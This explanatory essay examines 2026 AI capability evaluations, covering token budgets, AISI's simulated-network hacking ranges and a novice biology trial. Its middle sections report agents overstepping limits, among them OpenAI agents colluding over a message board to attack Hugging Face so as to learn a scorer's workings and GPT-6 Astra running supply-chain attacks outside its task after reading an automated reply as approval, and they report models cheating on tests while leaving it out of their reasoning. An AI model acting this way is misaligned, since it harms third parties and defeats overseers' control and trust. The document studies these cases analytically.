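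AISI also measures this gap as a time horizon. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in AISI's suite in May 2026 was 12 hours.

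A low token limit first hides an agent's ability to complete the longest tasks. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A serious attack on a company takes a skilled person many hours or days, so a test with a low token limit is most likely to miss the capabilities that matter most.

Someone assessing a model's danger needs to know what it can do for a person willing to spend $10, and the cheaper test gives the wrong answer. This is true even if the larger budget creates the ability instead of revealing it, as a defender of the safety claim could argue. On that view, the model builds up a long record of attempts and results and learns from it. The gain may well arise this way, which would fit the in-context learning explanation.

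Larger token budgets do not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak. Tests can also overstate a model's capability, because a model that exploits a flaw in a test may appear to have solved the task. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had examined for cheating had attempted it.

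### Attacks on simulated networks

Hacking exercises that test one skill at a time provide little evidence of whether a model could carry out a whole attack. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over. The first, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May) with the December results that Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

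| Range | Model | Results published (2026) | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
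| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that no model could carry out such an attack.

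Counting only complete takeovers also hides progress. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps before any model had finished the range. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April, when it became the first to finish. As with the ten-step task, small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack. If the steps were independent, a 30% chance of completing all 32 would require 96.3% reliability on each, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%. The real steps are surely not independent, and with ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be chance.

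The April and May results show what models can do against weak targets. The Last Ones had no active defenders, the model started with access to the network, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Zero Energy was a harder target. It had strong access controls and automated protection on its machines, and AISI had not planted a route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. If the error also affected GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, it did not make the range easy, because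 that model failed every time.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Both can be right, because better tools or a larger budget might improve the models' results, while human defenders would make the task harder.

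### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI told the model to attack in all of these ranges, so success is evidence of ability, not of a tendency to misuse that ability. Evidence about tendencies comes from cases where agents went beyond their instructions.

The largest known case happened at OpenAI in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking skills, a group of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI later invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

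The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. METR inferred that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

This partly fits Bonial and colleagues' view of strategic behaviour. The goal of passing the test came from the prompt, and the agents need not have had any larger aim to act as METR describes. But nobody at OpenAI wanted them to attack another company, so the case counts against step 3 of the safety argument, that the user controls what the model does.

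The incident also shows how much of an agent's context can come from other agents. By the afternoon of 11 July, the great majority of the agents then using the message board were taking part in the attack. They had read other agents' messages, including requests and assignments, and many acted on them.

The investigation was limited because three people had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The inferred motive is less certain than the counts because it depends partly on what the agents being studied wrote about their reasons. In its tests for cheating, AISI found that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning.

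The case does not show how often agents behave like this. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and the models in the test were running with reduced safeguards. An ordinary customer would therefore have been using a different system.

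AISI has measured rates in simulation. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave the model security tasks in a simulated environment, with the filters that normally block attacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people install, on targets outside its task:

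- GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs.
- GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.
- GPT-5.5 never did.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed parts of the local environment. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It also often asked for permission first, received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. The text Astra treated as permission was in its context, but no person had approved the request.

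The main weakness of these figures is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. A model might attack more readily when it thinks no one can be hurt, or less readily when it suspects a test. AISI still considers it possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

AISI found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs of its own tests on the live internet in late July. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, and most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI reports in its technical paper, quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog, that the attempts on real people and organisations failed and, as far as it knows, harmed no one. The paper does not settle how far the model recognised that the people were real.

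Four other incidents involving Claude models are weaker evidence of unrequested behaviour. According to Anthropic, the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that attacks a real company because it was told the company is imaginary has made a different kind of mistake from one that ignores a limit. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan and found no other case as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare, though the review depended on Claude's ability to spot them.

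AISI's rates for Astra do not describe the product that customers use, which includes standard safeguards that OpenAI designed to block such attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model.

### Forecasts that models overtook

AISI's trend estimates help show whether these capabilities were expected. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the earlier rate would multiply the horizon by about 2.8 and the later one by about 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

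The February estimate did not depend on any single model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one was left out. Only six tasks in the suite take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit. This put it clearly ahead of the trend, but the suite could not measure precisely how far. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

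The low token budgets that hide capabilities may also cause part of the surprise. AISI had set a limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. It later found that, for models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so tests with a small one understate both their ability and the rate of progress. Forecasters who extrapolate from these tests will tend to underestimate future capabilities.

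The institute also predicted, more specifically, that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the range took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, also solved it. The failed prediction is a little less striking because the configuration error made the network easier to attack than AISI had intended.

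These results only partly count against the predictability claim. AISI foresaw that models would get better at hacking and was wrong mostly about how fast. It failed to predict when a particular demanding task would become possible, and the averages for GPT-3 could not show this either. Progress on individual tasks is also uneven, and AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

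Although the forecast failed, someone with access to step counts, larger budgets and unfinished versions of the next model might have predicted the result. Lu and colleagues' claim was about how in-context learning grows with model size, but these models also differ in training, and the results do not show which change made the difference. The failure still matters for public safety, because a specialist government body with early access to many models did not predict the result.

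### Novices in the laboratory

The main counter-evidence comes from biology, where models have done very well on written tests. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions, and the best models now score far higher. AISI adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a trained researcher gives in a laboratory.

In a randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues directly tested whether models from mid-2025 helped with laboratory work. They found no significant benefit on the trial's primary outcome. If high scores on written tests translated readily into dangerous practical help, we would expect a clearer effect. The trial is therefore a good reason not to infer from a model's knowledge that a beginner can use it to do difficult laboratory work.

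The result is compatible with some benefit. If a trial of this size had two equal groups, and help from a model doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, the trial would detect that difference only about 40% of the time. The models are also older than any that completed AISI's ranges, so the result does not establish what 2026 models would do.

Novices may also be poor at eliciting what a model can do. Someone who does not know which step of an experiment went wrong may ask about the wrong one. The trial therefore measures what novices can elicit, which makes it a more realistic test of whether beginners become dangerous but less informative about what the model could contribute to a skilled user.

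More worryingly, models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had previously been out of their reach, according to a December 2025 announcement from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The two findings need not conflict, because models might help with some procedures and make little difference to a longer or harder one. But the trial deserves more weight on the work it covered, because it compared people with and without the models' help, and the announcement describes no such comparison.

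### What these cases can decide

None of the security test results refutes the 2026 account by Bonial and colleagues, because the systems tested were agents with tools, which that account does not cover. In 2024, however, the University of Bath called language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" without excluding such agents. That description is wrong for the agents in these tests, which carried out attacks that nobody had requested and passed a test that its designers had expected to remain unsolved beyond the year.

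AISI switched off safeguards that protect ordinary users. These safeguards affect the risk to the public, but they are additions to the model, and an inherently safe model would not need them.

The cases are much weaker evidence that models pose an existential threat. The Hugging Face attack was an attempt to pass a test, and no people defended the simulated networks. A person could accept every result here and still agree with Lu and colleagues that today's models do not threaten humanity's survival, though not for the reason they gave.

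The results also leave the mechanism unknown, because several explanations would produce the same score. On Zero Energy, AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up a solution, and AISI had not planted one. Most people would call this reasoning, but Bonial and colleagues could call it extrapolation from the large published literature on security, guided by the results of each experiment. OpenAI may also have trained the models on similar problems.

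Outsiders rarely have the access needed to find out. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face incident, METR set out what independent researchers would need to find the root cause of such behaviour. They would have to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for comparable episodes. Ideally, they would also remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changed. If it disappeared, training on those episodes would be the likely source. To test the mechanism claim, researchers would also have to give the base version of the same model the same tools and a record of successful attacks on other networks, and see how far it got.
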